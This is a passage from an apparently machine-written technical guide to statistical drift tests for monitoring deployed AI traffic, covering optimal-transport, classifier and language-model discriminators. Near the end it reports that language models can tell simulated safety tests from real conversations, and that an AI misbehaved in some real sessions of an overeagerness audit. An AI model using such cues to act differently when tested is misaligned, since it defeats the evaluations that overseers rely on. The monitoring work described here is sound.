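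Yan and Zhang divide MMD²ᵤ by an estimate of its standard deviation and compare the result with a normal distribution. This is valid when both the dimension and the sample size are large. In their simulations, the approximation was accurate even with 32 inputs per sample in 1,000 dimensions. For low-dimensional representations, such as a single risk score, the statistic does not follow a normal distribution, so a threshold taken from the normal distribution would be wrong.

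Chatterjee and Bhattacharya simulate how the statistic would vary without drift by multiplying the entries of the similarity table by random normal weights. For their combined test, this had about the same power and false-alarm rate as using permutations and took much less time.

An operator can also split each sample in half, estimate the witness function on one half, and run an ordinary t-test on its values in the other. If the test halves are reasonably large, this test needs no reshuffling, whatever the dimension of the data. Without drift, the split estimate of MMD² is about 1.4 times as noisy as the estimate made without splitting, so detecting the same small drift takes roughly 40 percent more data.

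## Optimal-transport tests: Wasserstein distance and its variants

With a Gaussian kernel, an input far from all the reference inputs adds almost the same amount to MMD however far away it is. Transport tests, by contrast, measure how far the inputs have moved. They go back to Gaspard Monge's 1781 problem of how to carry a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least effort.

### Moving one sample onto the other

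A transport plan π specifies how much probability mass to carry from each point x to each point y. It must use up the first distribution and fill the second exactly. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the mass travels under the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = min over plans π of Σ π(x, y) · ‖x − y‖.

Monge's original version of optimal transport required all the mass at one point to go to the same place. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, credit the modern version to Leonid Kantorovich, who allowed a plan to split the mass at a point among several destinations. Splitting the mass makes it possible to compare samples of different sizes.

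In one dimension, pairing values in sorted order gives the transport plan with the smallest average move. In the earlier permutation example, the reference requests had 12, 15, 18 and 21 words and the window's had 19, 24, 27 and 30. Pairing them in order gives moves of 7, 9, 9 and 9 words, so the distance is 8.5 words. This equals the difference in means because the window's request is longer in every pair. If the window's requests had 9, 15, 18 and 24 words, the means would match, but the distance would still be (3 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 = 1.5 words.

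For samples of any size, the distance is the area between the two cumulative distributions:

W = ∫ |F_ref(t) − F_win(t)| dt.

The KS statistic is the largest height of the same gap, so it ignores how far the gap extends. For example, with 10,000 inputs in each sample, the KS test missed the earlier rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent in requests with a risk score above 0.9, because the gap was only 0.004. Suppose the high scores average 0.95 and the others cluster around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.004 × 0.90 = 0.0036, while two samples of this size without drift are typically a little under 0.001 apart, so a Wasserstein test would probably detect the rise. But if the other scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the distance would be 0.002 and the typical distance without drift about 0.004, so the test would probably miss the rise.

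### The assignment problem

In two or more dimensions, the inputs have no natural order to sort them by. With n inputs in each sample, computing the Wasserstein distance requires calculating all n² distances between the two samples and finding the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance. This is the assignment problem, and the standard exact method, the Hungarian algorithm, takes roughly n³ steps, or a billion for 1,000 inputs per sample and a trillion for 10,000.

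A permutation test repeats this computation for every reshuffling, because each one creates a new assignment problem. With 10,000 inputs per sample, 999 reshufflings would take about 10¹⁵ steps.

### Why the distance converges so slowly

Two samples from the same distribution almost always differ, so the Wasserstein distance between them is above zero even without drift. In high dimensions, this distance is large and shrinks very slowly as the samples grow.

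Chewi and colleagues prove this for a distribution that is uniform on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1:

1. Take any n points, and cut the cube into 2n small cubes, each with sides of length (2n)^(−1/d).
2. The points occupy at most n of the small cubes, so at least half of the probability lies in empty ones.
3. A fixed share of that probability lies well inside an empty cube and has to travel a distance proportional to the cube's side to reach any point.

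The Wasserstein distance between a sample of n points and the distribution in d dimensions is at least a constant times n^(−1/d), however the points are arranged. For three or more dimensions, Chewi and colleagues also prove an upper bound that shrinks at the same rate.

Halving the error in d dimensions therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much in 10 dimensions and about 4.3 billion times in 32. Going from 10,000 inputs to a million reduces the error by only 13 percent in 32 dimensions. In one dimension, where the error shrinks like 1/√n, the same increase reduces it by 90 percent.

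The rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which for an embedding can be much lower than the number of coordinates. But even 32 dimensions are too many for an accurate estimate.

### What a permutation threshold repairs

The slow convergence does not cause false alarms if the threshold comes from a permutation test. The shuffled samples are also far apart for lack of data, so the threshold includes this bias. With bounded data, the distance fluctuates around its average by about 1/√n, so a drift that raises the average by much more than this will trigger an alarm in any dimension. For example, the test easily detects a change that moves every input much further than the typical gap between neighbours.

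The loss of power affects subtler drifts. If inputs move less than the gap between neighbouring points, the measured Wasserstein distance may barely change. Chewi and colleagues conclude that a Wasserstein test needs a sample size exponential in the dimension to have reasonable power against every difference of a given Wasserstein size, including the hardest to detect. They explain that the test covers so many kinds of difference that it "spreads thin". A comparison of means ignores most differences but detects a shift in the mean very accurately.

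Other procedures do better even in the worst case. When the reference distribution is known exactly, the smallest Wasserstein distance that a test can reliably detect shrinks like n^(−2/d), so halving it in 32 dimensions takes about 65,000 times as much data rather than 4.3 billion times as much. For two samples, the best rate is n^(−c/d) for some constant c greater than 1.

Certifying that a drift is small is harder than detecting that it exists. Chewi and colleagues report that a test can distinguish a distance below some margin from one above twice that margin only if the margin is at least about n^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors. An equivalence test based on the Wasserstein distance between embeddings is therefore usually impractical. The same problem limits the earlier bound on the misbehaviour rate, which multiplies this distance by a Lipschitz constant.

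### Sliced Wasserstein: averaging over random directions

The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both samples onto a direction, computes the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the projections, and averages this distance over all directions. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, because a distribution's projections onto all directions determine it.

Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, turned this distance into a permutation test:

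1. Draw L random directions and keep them for the whole test.
2. Project all the inputs onto each direction and sort them.
3. Compute the one-dimensional distance in each direction and average the results.
4. Shuffle the sample labels and repeat step 3. The sorted lists stay the same.

With L directions, N inputs in total, d coordinates per input and B reshufflings, the number of operations is roughly proportional to L·N·(d + log N + B). Comparing two samples of 1,000 embeddings, each with 768 coordinates, takes about 3.6 billion operations with 1,000 directions and 999 reshufflings, compared with about a trillion for exact matching.

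Like any valid permutation test, it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for every sample size. Tran and Schreuder prove that, for data within a bounded region, it has high power whenever the sliced distance exceeds a constant divided by √min(L, n), where L is the number of directions and n is the size of the smaller sample. L should therefore grow with n. They also show that no test can improve on the 1/√n rate in the worst case, which makes this rate minimax-optimal. If the test averages squared distances, the guarantee applies to the squared distance, so the smallest distance it covers shrinks only like n^(−1/4).

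The dimension affects the sliced distance itself, although it does not appear in this rate. If one coordinate shifts by one standard deviation and the others stay the same, the full Wasserstein distance is 1 in any dimension. But most random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the shift, so the average projected shift is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.10 in 60 dimensions and 0.03 in 768.

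This dilution probably helps explain the test's weakest result, in an experiment with a shifted mean, where it had less power than MMD with a Gaussian, Laplace or linear kernel. With 140 inputs per sample, adding directions steadily increased its power but also its running time. The directions are independent of each other, so a graphics processor can handle many at once.

Tran and Schreuder's other experiments were more favourable to the sliced test. When two of 60 coordinates became 2.7 times as spread out, it did about as well as MMD with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel. It was much better than MMD with a Gaussian kernel at distinguishing points on the surface of a five-dimensional ball from points throughout it, though MMD with a Laplace kernel was best. It also distinguished images of sixes from a mixture with 15 percent nines. The sliced test was rarely the best, but it doesn't require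 choosing a kernel or bandwidth. In 60 dimensions with 50 inputs per sample and no drift, it raised false alarms in 4.8 to 5.0 percent of trials.

### Searching for the most different direction

The max-sliced distance uses the direction in which the two samples differ most. In the example above, it would measure the shift in one coordinate at its full size of 1 rather than 0.03.

The search can also find differences that are due to chance. In 768 dimensions, some direction almost always separates two samples of 100 inputs perfectly, even without drift. A permutation test accounts for this if it repeats the search after every reshuffling, but the distances it finds without drift can be so large that the test misses real drift.

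Wang, Gao and Xie (2020), in *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance*, define the projected distance as the largest Wasserstein distance between the samples after projection onto k perpendicular directions instead of one. The main error term shrinks like n^(−1/k) for k of 3 or more, so with k = 3, halving it takes 8 times as much data, compared with 2^d times without projection. Their bound also includes a term that grows with the average squared length of the inputs, which usually increases with the number of coordinates.

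The thresholds that Wang and colleagues derived from theory were too conservative in practice, so they used 100 reshufflings instead. Their p-value was the share of reshufflings with a larger distance, without the added 1 described earlier. At a threshold of 0.05, the false-alarm rate can therefore reach about 5.9 percent.

With 75 or 100 inputs per sample, the projected test had more power than MMD with the median heuristic to detect a shift of one standard deviation in one of up to 120 coordinates, or a doubling of the spread in two of up to 60. Later comparisons were mixed. Tran and Schreuder also found that the projected test was the best at detecting a change in spread, but it did poorly on the ball and its surface. In the results below, it also did worse than MMD on a different kind of mean shift.

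The projected test's directions help an operator interpret an alarm. The operator can sort requests by their position along a direction and read those at either end.

### The neural projection test

Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, combine projection with a neural network. They use the fact that the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference in averages over functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the same form that gave the bound on the misbehaviour rate. Their test tries to learn such a function:

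1. Split both samples in half.
2. On the first half, search for k directions that give a large Wasserstein distance, with a penalty that favours directions involving few coordinates.
3. Train a network on the projected data to give outputs whose averages differ as much as possible between the samples, while limiting how steeply the outputs can change.
4. On the second half, compute the difference between the network's average outputs and divide it by its standard error.
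5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for nine combinations of k and the penalty, adjust the results for their correlations, and take the largest in absolute value.

Without drift, the final statistic has approximately the same distribution as the largest absolute value among nine independent standard normal variables. The threshold at the 0.05 level is therefore about 2.77, and the test needs no reshuffling of the data.

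Hu and Lin compared the test with others on samples of 250 inputs. The table gives the share of trials in which each test raised an alarm as the number of coordinates rose from 60 to 500. The kernel test used a Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic, and the projected test used k = 3.

| What changed | Neural test | Projected test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means, mostly of the first few coordinates | 91% → 68% | 69% → 14% | 91% → 34% |
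| Variances, mostly of the first few coordinates | 100% → 100% | 100% → 50% | 96% → 7% |
| Distribution of five coordinates, with the same means and variances | 100% → 100% | 100% → 12% | 100% → 8% |
| Dependence among 60 coordinates | 100% → 100% | 100% → 14% | 94% → 5% |

The neural test clearly did best in 500 dimensions. The deep-kernel MMD test of Liu and colleagues, which also learns from half the data, raised an alarm in only 6 to 12 percent of trials, apparently because 250 inputs per sample were too few to train its kernel.

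These drifts suit a method that looks for a few important coordinates, because the first two are concentrated in a handful of coordinates and the last affects 60 out of 500. The ranking could be different for a drift spread thinly over a whole embedding. The power guarantee is weaker than the experiments suggest, because the smallest drift it covers grows with the number of coordinates.

The threshold is only approximate. A version with a different limit on the number of coordinates raised false alarms in 5.8 percent of trials on normal data and 7.0 percent on other data. The result also depends on how the data are split. Hu and Lin found that combining p-values from several random splits increased power, with little gain beyond five splits.

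### Smoothing the plan: Sinkhorn

A different approach keeps all the dimensions but makes the optimisation easier. It adds a penalty to the cost of a plan:

Σ π_ij · ‖x_i − y_j‖ + λ · Σ π_ij · log(π_ij / (a_i b_j)).

Here a_i and b_j are the weights of the inputs, usually 1/n and 1/m. The penalty is zero when the plan spreads each input's mass across the other sample in proportion to that sample's weights, and it grows as the plan concentrates that mass on fewer inputs. The number λ sets the amount of smoothing.

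The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the best smoothed plan by rescaling a table whose entries start at a_i b_j · exp(−‖x_i − y_j‖/λ). It rescales each row to the correct total, then each column, and repeats until the row and column totals are all correct. Each pass takes about n² operations, or 100 million when each sample contains 10,000 inputs, and a smaller λ requires more passes.

The smoothed cost OT_λ is above zero even between a distribution and itself. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this:

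S_λ(P, Q) = OT_λ(P, Q) − ½ OT_λ(P, P) − ½ OT_λ(Q, Q).

As λ approaches zero, S_λ approaches the Wasserstein distance. As λ becomes very large, the best plan pairs inputs independently of their distance, so S_λ approaches half the energy distance. Tran and Schreuder cite a 2017 survey by Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi that describes smoothed transport as connecting the Wasserstein distance to kernel measures.

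For a fixed λ and bounded data, the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, but the constant factor can be very large when λ is small and the dimension is high. In high dimensions, an operator therefore cannot both approximate the Wasserstein distance closely and keep the error small. Chewi and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of smoothing, which adds normal noise to both distributions. The error again shrinks like 1/√n, with a constant that grows exponentially with the dimension.

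The Sinkhorn divergence is a valid test statistic when used with a permutation test, but it must be recomputed for each permutation. Neither Tran and Schreuder nor Hu and Lin included it in their experiments. With heavy smoothing, it should perform much like energy distance, which takes less computation.

### Ranks and derangements

Many one-dimensional tests, including the KS test, use only the order of the values. Their thresholds can be calculated in advance because, without drift, every assignment of ranks to the two samples is equally likely. Deb and Sen proposed in 2023 to define ranks in higher dimensions by optimal transport. Their method pools the samples, spreads the same number of reference points uniformly over a cube, and finds the one-to-one matching with the smallest total squared distance. Each input's matched point is its rank, and the rank energy test computes the energy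 distance between the two samples' ranks.

In October 2026, *High-dimensional two-sample testing* showed that this test loses power when the dimension far exceeds the sample size. With 20 inputs per sample, its power against a shift of 0.5 in every coordinate fell rapidly as the dimension rose towards 2,048. When the variance of every coordinate doubled, its power stayed near the 5 percent false-alarm rate whatever the dimension.

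This happens because all matchings have nearly the same total squared distance. In the experiment with a shifted mean, the squared distance from an input to a reference point, divided by the number of coordinates, approaches 4/3 for an unshifted input and 13/12 for a shifted one, whichever reference point is used. The matching with the smallest total is therefore essentially random, and the ranks contain almost no information about which sample an input came from.

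Replacing the uniform reference points with two well-separated clusters restored the power to detect the shift in the mean, but only when the clusters were separated in a suitable direction. Using the unsquared distance helped detect the change in variance. But a good choice of reference points depends on the drift, which the operator does not know in advance.

*High-dimensional two-sample testing* proposes a test that needs no reference points. It pools the two samples and matches the inputs to each other using a derangement, a matching in which no input is matched to itself. The test finds the derangement with the smallest total distance and counts the links between the two samples. If the samples differ, inputs mostly link to others from their own sample, so a low count is evidence of drift.

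In the word-count example, the best pairing links 12 with 15, 18 with 19, 21 with 24, and 27 with 30. Two of the four pairs join a reference request to a window request. A count of two or fewer occurs in 54 of the 70 possible splits, so the p-value is 0.77, compared with 0.057 for the difference in means. The count ignores how far the samples have moved, and with so few inputs it loses nearly all the evidence.

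The matching does not depend on the sample labels, so the computer solves the assignment problem only once. A normal approximation can also replace the reshuffling. With 2,000 inputs in total, it gave the threshold about 2,300 times faster than the permutation method, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 4.0 to 5.7 percent across the experiments. Another version links all the inputs in a single loop. Its threshold can be calculated in advance, but finding the shortest loop is so hard that the software approximates it.

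Both versions had excellent power in the two experiments where the rank energy test failed. With at least six inputs per sample, their power approaches 1 as the dimension grows, provided that the average difference in the coordinates' means or the difference in their average variance does not shrink to zero. This condition lets the total drift grow with the dimension, and Reddi and colleagues criticised earlier studies of kernel tests for allowing that. A weaker condition also suffices, but the result does not cover a fixed shift in one coordinate.

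Further experiments, which did not include the rank energy test, gave mixed results. One simulation compared a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one with the same mean and covariance, using 50 inputs per sample. The power of the derangement tests approached 1 as the dimension rose, while MMD, energy distance and two tests based on neighbouring points stayed below 0.4. MMD and energy distance did better on a shift in the mean. On real data, the derangement tests did well on recordings of lightning, particularly when they measured distance as the sum of absolute differences between coordinates. They did worse than MMD on gene activity in tumour and normal tissue.

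### When to choose transport

Wasserstein distance is most clearly useful in drift monitoring for a single numeric feature with meaningful units, such as request length, response time or a risk score. The distance has the same units as the feature, so "the average request moved by 8.5 words" is easier to interpret than a KS gap or an MMD value. When there is drift, a p-value keeps shrinking as more data arrive, while the distance settles at the size of the drift. Sorting the values makes the calculation fast even for millions of requests.

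Wasserstein distance depends on how far inputs move, which is useful when large moves matter more than small ones. A request whose risk score rises from 0.05 to 0.95 adds nine times as much to the distance as one whose score rises from 0.05 to 0.15. But this also makes the test vulnerable to outliers. In a window of 1,000 requests, a single 50,000-word document adds about 50 words to the distance in input length. If the reference sample is the same size, the document adds about as much to the distance in every shuffle of a permutation test, so the test can miss a real change of ten words. Taking logarithms or capping the length helps, but the operator has to choose to do so before looking at the window.

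For embeddings, the sliced test is a reasonable choice when the operator has no good reason to prefer a particular kernel. The neural test is worth its extra complexity if each window has at least a few hundred requests and the drift is likely to affect only a small part of the representation. Neither the sliced nor the projected distance can replace the full distance in the bound on the misbehaviour rate, because both are at most as large as the full distance and can be small when it is large.

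## Classifier-based tests: can a model tell old traffic from new?

A classifier two-sample test trains a model to distinguish reference inputs from recent ones, then checks whether it beats guessing on inputs that were not in its training data. If the traffic hasn't changed, there is nothing to learn, and the accuracy should be close to 50 percent. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

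1. Take equal numbers of inputs from the reference sample and the deployment window. Label the reference inputs 0 and the window inputs 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that an input has label 1.
4. On the held-out set, count a probability above one-half as a 1, and compute the share of correct labels.
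5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would give.

### The threshold

Without drift, each held-out answer is right with probability one-half, however good or bad the classifier. The accuracy on n held-out inputs then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). With 1,000 held-out inputs, half from each sample, the standard deviation is 0.0158, and the one-sided threshold at the 0.05 level is

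0.5 + 1.645 × 0.0158 = 0.526.

The test raises an alarm if the classifier's accuracy exceeds about 52.6 percent. With 100 held-out inputs the threshold is 58.2 percent, and with 10,000 it is 50.8 percent.

If the held-out set has 99 reference inputs for every window input, a classifier that always predicts "reference" is right 99 percent of the time. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) correct for this imbalance in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* by computing accuracy on each sample separately and averaging the two, so chance accuracy is 50 percent whatever the sample sizes.

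The 52.6 percent threshold is too strict when the new inputs are rare. Suppose 1 percent of the window is new and the classifier flags exactly those inputs. Its accuracy is only 50.5 percent, too low to raise an alarm. But it has flagged five of the 1,000 held-out inputs, all from the window. Shuffling the held-out labels would produce this result only 3.1 percent of the time, so a permutation test raises an alarm. The threshold is stricter because its formula assumes a classifier that flags half of all inputs, and the accuracy of such a classifier varies more by chance. In practice, the classifier would have to learn to recognise the new inputs from about five examples in the training set.

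### From accuracy to total variation

Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels as new. Its accuracy over the two distributions, with equal weight on each, is

a = ½ · Q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ · (Q(A) − P(A)).

Total variation is the largest difference in probability over any set, so it is at least Q(A) − P(A), and therefore

TV(P, Q) ≥ 2a − 1.

A true accuracy of 55 percent implies a total variation of at least 0.10. The measured accuracy is uncertain, so an operator should put the lower end of a confidence interval into the formula. For example, 56 percent on 1,000 held-out inputs has a one-sided 95 percent lower limit of about 53.4 percent, which gives a total variation of at least 0.068.

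The inequality is an equality only for the best possible classifier. An accuracy of 50 percent may mean that the traffic is unchanged, or that the classifier is too simple or had too little training data. Like the earlier lower bounds on total variation, the formula therefore can't give an upper bound on the misbehaviour rate.

The choice of classifier also determines which changes are detectable. In the earlier example, "child" and a sedative's name start to appear together without either becoming more common. A logistic regression on the presence of the two words cannot detect this, because neither word's frequency has changed. A classifier that can combine the words could reach 59 percent accuracy. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) likewise criticizes bag-of-words classifiers for responding only to word frequencies. It instead uses a network with two layers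 of the GPT-2 language model's design, which is small enough to limit overfitting.

### Accuracy and power

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's power. If the true accuracy is ½ + g and the held-out set has n inputs, the power at the 0.05 level is

Φ( (g√n − 0.822) / √(¼ − g²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the formula to several accuracies:

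| True accuracy | Total variation is at least | 100 held-out inputs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 7% | 16% | 64% |
| 53% | 0.06 | 15% | 60% | over 99% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 26% | 94% | over 99% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 64% | over 99% | over 99% |

A mediocre classifier can detect drift if the held-out set is large. Kim and colleagues prove that the test's power approaches 1 as the data grow, for any classifier in any dimension, provided that the classifier's true accuracy stays above one-half by some fixed amount.

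An earlier version of that work, by Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), shows why a test can succeed with much less data than accurate classification needs. For a fixed difference in means between two normal distributions, accurate classification needs a sample size that grows in proportion to the dimension d, while a powerful test needs one that grows only somewhat faster than √d. If one of 768 independent coordinates shifts by one standard deviation, the best possible classifier is right 69 percent of the time. By their formula, a linear classifier trained on 50 inputs from each sample is right only 53.5 percent of the time, but even that is easy to distinguish from chance with a few thousand held-out inputs.

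### What splitting costs

Splitting the data creates the same trade-off as it does for learned kernels, and *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (2019) calls it the main drawback of classifier tests. This trade-off probably explains why the domain classifier of Rabanser and colleagues detected almost no drift with 10 images.

Kim and colleagues calculated the loss of power for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between two normal distributions with different means and the same covariance. They compared it with variants of Hotelling's test, which compare the means directly. The classifier has the most power when the data are split evenly between training and testing. Its power then depends on the dimension, the sample size and the shift in the same way as Hotelling's, but its relative efficiency is 1/√π, or about 0.564, so it needs about 77 percent more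 data to match the direct test.

Splitting the data accounts for a factor of 1/√2 in this loss, and reducing each score to 0 or 1 accounts for another factor of √(2/π). In the example with 768 coordinates and 100 inputs per sample, comparing the means directly has a power of 36 percent, about the same as MMD. Splitting the data but keeping continuous scores gives 23 percent, and using accuracy gives 18 percent.

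These figures favour Hotelling's test, which is designed for a difference in means. Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test like this when data are scarce and the operator can say in advance what kind of change matters. They recommend a classifier when data are plentiful and structured, as images are, and the possible differences are hard to specify. The classifier's disadvantage is also smaller when the data have heavy tails, because an extreme input counts as only one right or wrong answer. For the heaviest tails their theory covers, the relative efficiency approaches 0.75.

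### Keeping the scores continuous

Accuracy is the same whether the classifier assigns an input a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Liu and colleagues point out that discarding the classifier's confidence in this way makes the statistic much noisier. They describe a simple alternative that compares the average logit (the classifier's output before conversion to a probability) of the held-out window inputs with that of the held-out reference inputs.

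The operator can also compare the ranks of the classifier's scores. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random window input scores higher than a random reference input, and is 0.5 without drift. The Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value for the AUC. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses the estimated probabilities to build a statistic that approximates the likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful test for distinguishing two known distributions. With enough data, this test should keep all the information that accuracy discards.

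### Using more of the data

Cross-fitting lets the test use every input as held-out data. The operator divides the data into, say, five parts, trains five classifiers that each leave out one part, and uses each classifier to score the part it left out. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new inputs, each classifier trains on 1,600 inputs and all 2,000 get scored, whereas an even split would train on 1,000 and score the other 1,000.

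The five classifiers share most of their training data, so their errors are not independent and the 52.6 percent formula no longer applies exactly. A permutation test fixes this if it repeats the whole procedure, including the training, after every reshuffling. With 999 reshufflings, this requires training almost 5,000 more classifiers. For a related test, *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) uses a version that takes less computation. It keeps one classifier fixed and applies cross-fitting only to the rest of the calculation.

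Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing*, recover some of the lost power in another way. They train an autoencoder on all the inputs, including the held-out ones, without labels for which sample each came from. They then train the classifier on the autoencoder's representation of half the data and run a permutation test on the other half. This does not raise the false-alarm rate, because the autoencoder treats both samples alike. Fitting it to the reference sample alone can raise that rate. Tian and colleagues report more power than existing tests on synthetic data and two image collections.

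### Classifiers and learned kernels

Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared their test with kernel tests on conference papers from different fields, such as deep learning and neuroscience. A network with a single layer of 20 neurons detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of fields, with 138 to 394 held-out papers. The full MMD test's power ranged from 88 to 100 percent, and the linear-time version's from 24 to 97 percent. On photographs of facial expressions, the classifier and the full MMD test both had almost 100 percent power. More flexible classifiers did not noticeably improve the results.

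These kernels were not deep networks. Liu and colleagues show that the accuracy test is itself an MMD test with a very crude kernel, for which MMD equals |a − ½|. They argue that a learned deep kernel can do better for two reasons. First, it is trained to maximise the test's power directly, rather than to minimise prediction error as a classifier is. Second, training fixes only the deep kernel's representation, so the test can still use the held-out data to find the most informative comparison within it, whereas a classifier applies one fixed function to those data. Their experiments support both arguments, although deep kernels did poorly with Hu and Lin's small samples.

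### Why training accuracy proves nothing

Some direction in 768 dimensions almost always separates two samples of 100 inputs each, even without drift. A linear classifier can find it because fitting the 200 labels means solving 200 equations with 769 unknowns (768 weights and a constant). The classifier therefore labels all 200 inputs correctly, and would do so however the labels were assigned. Without drift, it would be right about new inputs only half the time. Even with about 1,500 inputs in total, a random assignment of labels has roughly an even chance of being perfectly separable.

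If a classifier can fit its training data perfectly, its training accuracy will be 100 percent even when the traffic hasn't changed, so an operator who treated that accuracy as evidence would see drift every week. Retraining the classifier each time the old and new labels are reshuffled prevents these false alarms, but the test then can't detect real drift, because every reshuffling also gives 100 percent. Training accuracy can still be useful when the inputs have few dimensions, where it tended to have more power than held-out accuracy in simulations by Kim and colleagues. Held-out accuracy had slightly more power in their simulations with 200 dimensions and 200 inputs per sample.

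Overfitting can also remove the power of more elaborate tests. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, trained classifiers to agree with an existing model on old data and disagree with it on new data. The rate of disagreement is normally higher when the new data have drifted. But when large networks were trained for too long, they disagreed with the model on almost every new input, with or without drift, so the test became uninformative. Stopping training early prevented this.

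Held-out accuracy is reliable only if the held-out set is separate from the training set. If one nurse's template appears in both, the classifier can memorise it and seem to have found a general change. The operator should therefore keep each user's requests together, as with reshuffling. The operator can compare any number of classifiers within the training set, but picking the one with the best held-out accuracy raises the false-alarm rate.

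### Language models as the discriminator

A language model can compare texts without training on either sample, so the operator doesn't have to set aside half the data for training. But it needs some description of the difference to look for. If an operator shows it two requests and only asks which came from last spring, it can use little besides clues such as mentions of recent events.

A model can more easily tell two kinds of traffic apart when it already has a concept of the difference. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed language models a simulated safety test and a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. They balanced the order of the two. With an unmodified testing tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the real conversation about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 about 99 percent.

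Choosing between two texts is easier than labelling one, so the formula 2a − 1 doesn't apply to these figures. If the model picks correctly with probability a, total variation is at least 1 − √(2(1 − a)). An accuracy of 90 percent therefore implies a total variation of at least 0.55, not 0.80.

For ordinary drift, an operator could adapt a method from *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), which compares texts written by two models. A language model reads examples from both sets and describes the differences in at most 100 words. Another model receives a description and one held-out text, with the text's source hidden, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the text fits one of the sets. A Mann–Whitney test checks whether the scores separate the two sets, with a correction for testing several descriptions. Applied to traffic,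 this method could produce an alarm that includes an explanation, such as "more questions about doses".

The results depend on the judging model and on details of the prompt. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that accuracy changed when the system prompt and tool descriptions came before the conversation instead of after it, and when a different model did the judging. They also compared ordinary simulated tests with tests that ran inside real coding software. The tests in real software were judged more realistic in 59 percent of direct comparisons with the simulated ones, but were judged more realistic than real transcripts slightly less often (13.6 versus 15.8 percent). These win rates therefore don't behave like a distance, and an operator can't use them to rank several weeks of traffic by how much each has drifted. An operator who uses this method for monitoring should keep the model version,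 prompt and format fixed. Tuning the prompt is a form of training, so an operator who does it, as Williams and colleagues did over eight rounds for their discriminator, needs fresh data for the test.

A classifier may also rely on a difference that the operator doesn't care about. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a judge tries to tell simulated tests from real sessions. The AI misbehaved in 10 of the 30 real sessions, so that the judge can't identify the tests by misbehaviour alone.

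The cost depends mainly on the length of the texts. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, comparing two 1,000-token chats costs 0.6 cents, and a thousand such comparisons cost $6. Ahlqvist and colleagues allowed coding transcripts of up to 70,000 tokens. Comparing two transcripts of that length would cost 42 cents, and the 1,152 judgments in one of their checks would cost about $480 at that rate.

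Those 1,152 judgments are not independent, because they came from only 48 transcripts, each used in many pairs. The coin-toss threshold would therefore be far too low. The threshold is valid if an operator uses each conversation in only one pair and randomises the order within the pair.

### Reading the highest-scoring inputs

When a classifier raises an alarm, its scores can be used to rank which inputs to read first. If the training set has equal numbers from both samples and the estimated probabilities are accurate, an input with score s is s/(1 − s) times as common in the window as in the reference sample, so a score of 0.9 means nine times as common.

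Suppose nurses sent 50 of the 5,000 requests in a held-out window and none of the requests in the reference sample. A random draw of 50 requests from the window would probably include none from a nurse. If the classifier ranks the nurses' requests highest, the top 50 contain all of them. The reference inputs with the lowest scores are also worth reading, since they show which kinds of request have become rarer.

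Sometimes the list reveals a fault in the comparison. If all the top requests share a new date format, the classifier has probably detected a change in the logging software, and the operator can remove the dates and retrain it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also suggest looking at the features the classifier relies on most, which would expose the dates too.

The reviewer should read held-out inputs, because a classifier can give training inputs high scores just because it has memorised them. Some requests will always score highest, even when nothing has changed, so a reviewer who reads them before checking the p-value may see a pattern in noise.

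## Comparing power and cost across the tests

The studies described so far used different data, sample sizes and kinds of drift, so their power figures aren't comparable. A fair comparison requires running every test on the same drifts and timing each one. Particle physicists have built an unusually thorough benchmark of this kind. They want to replace slow simulations of particle collisions with fast neural networks, and need to check that the networks' output has the same distribution as the simulations'.

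### A benchmark from particle physics

Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, compared five tests on artificial data in 5, 20 and 100 dimensions, with 10,000 to 100,000 points per sample. The data followed either a single normal distribution with correlated coordinates or a mixture of several normal distributions. They also used simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. They altered the data in seven ways, each with an adjustable strength ε:

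- Shifting each coordinate by a random amount of up to ε.
- Stretching each coordinate by a random factor of up to 1 + ε.
- Shuffling a fraction ε of each coordinate's values among the points. This weakens the correlations but leaves the distribution of each coordinate unchanged.
- Raising the size of every value to the power 1 + ε, or to the power 1 − ε.
- Adding normal noise to every value, or uniform noise.

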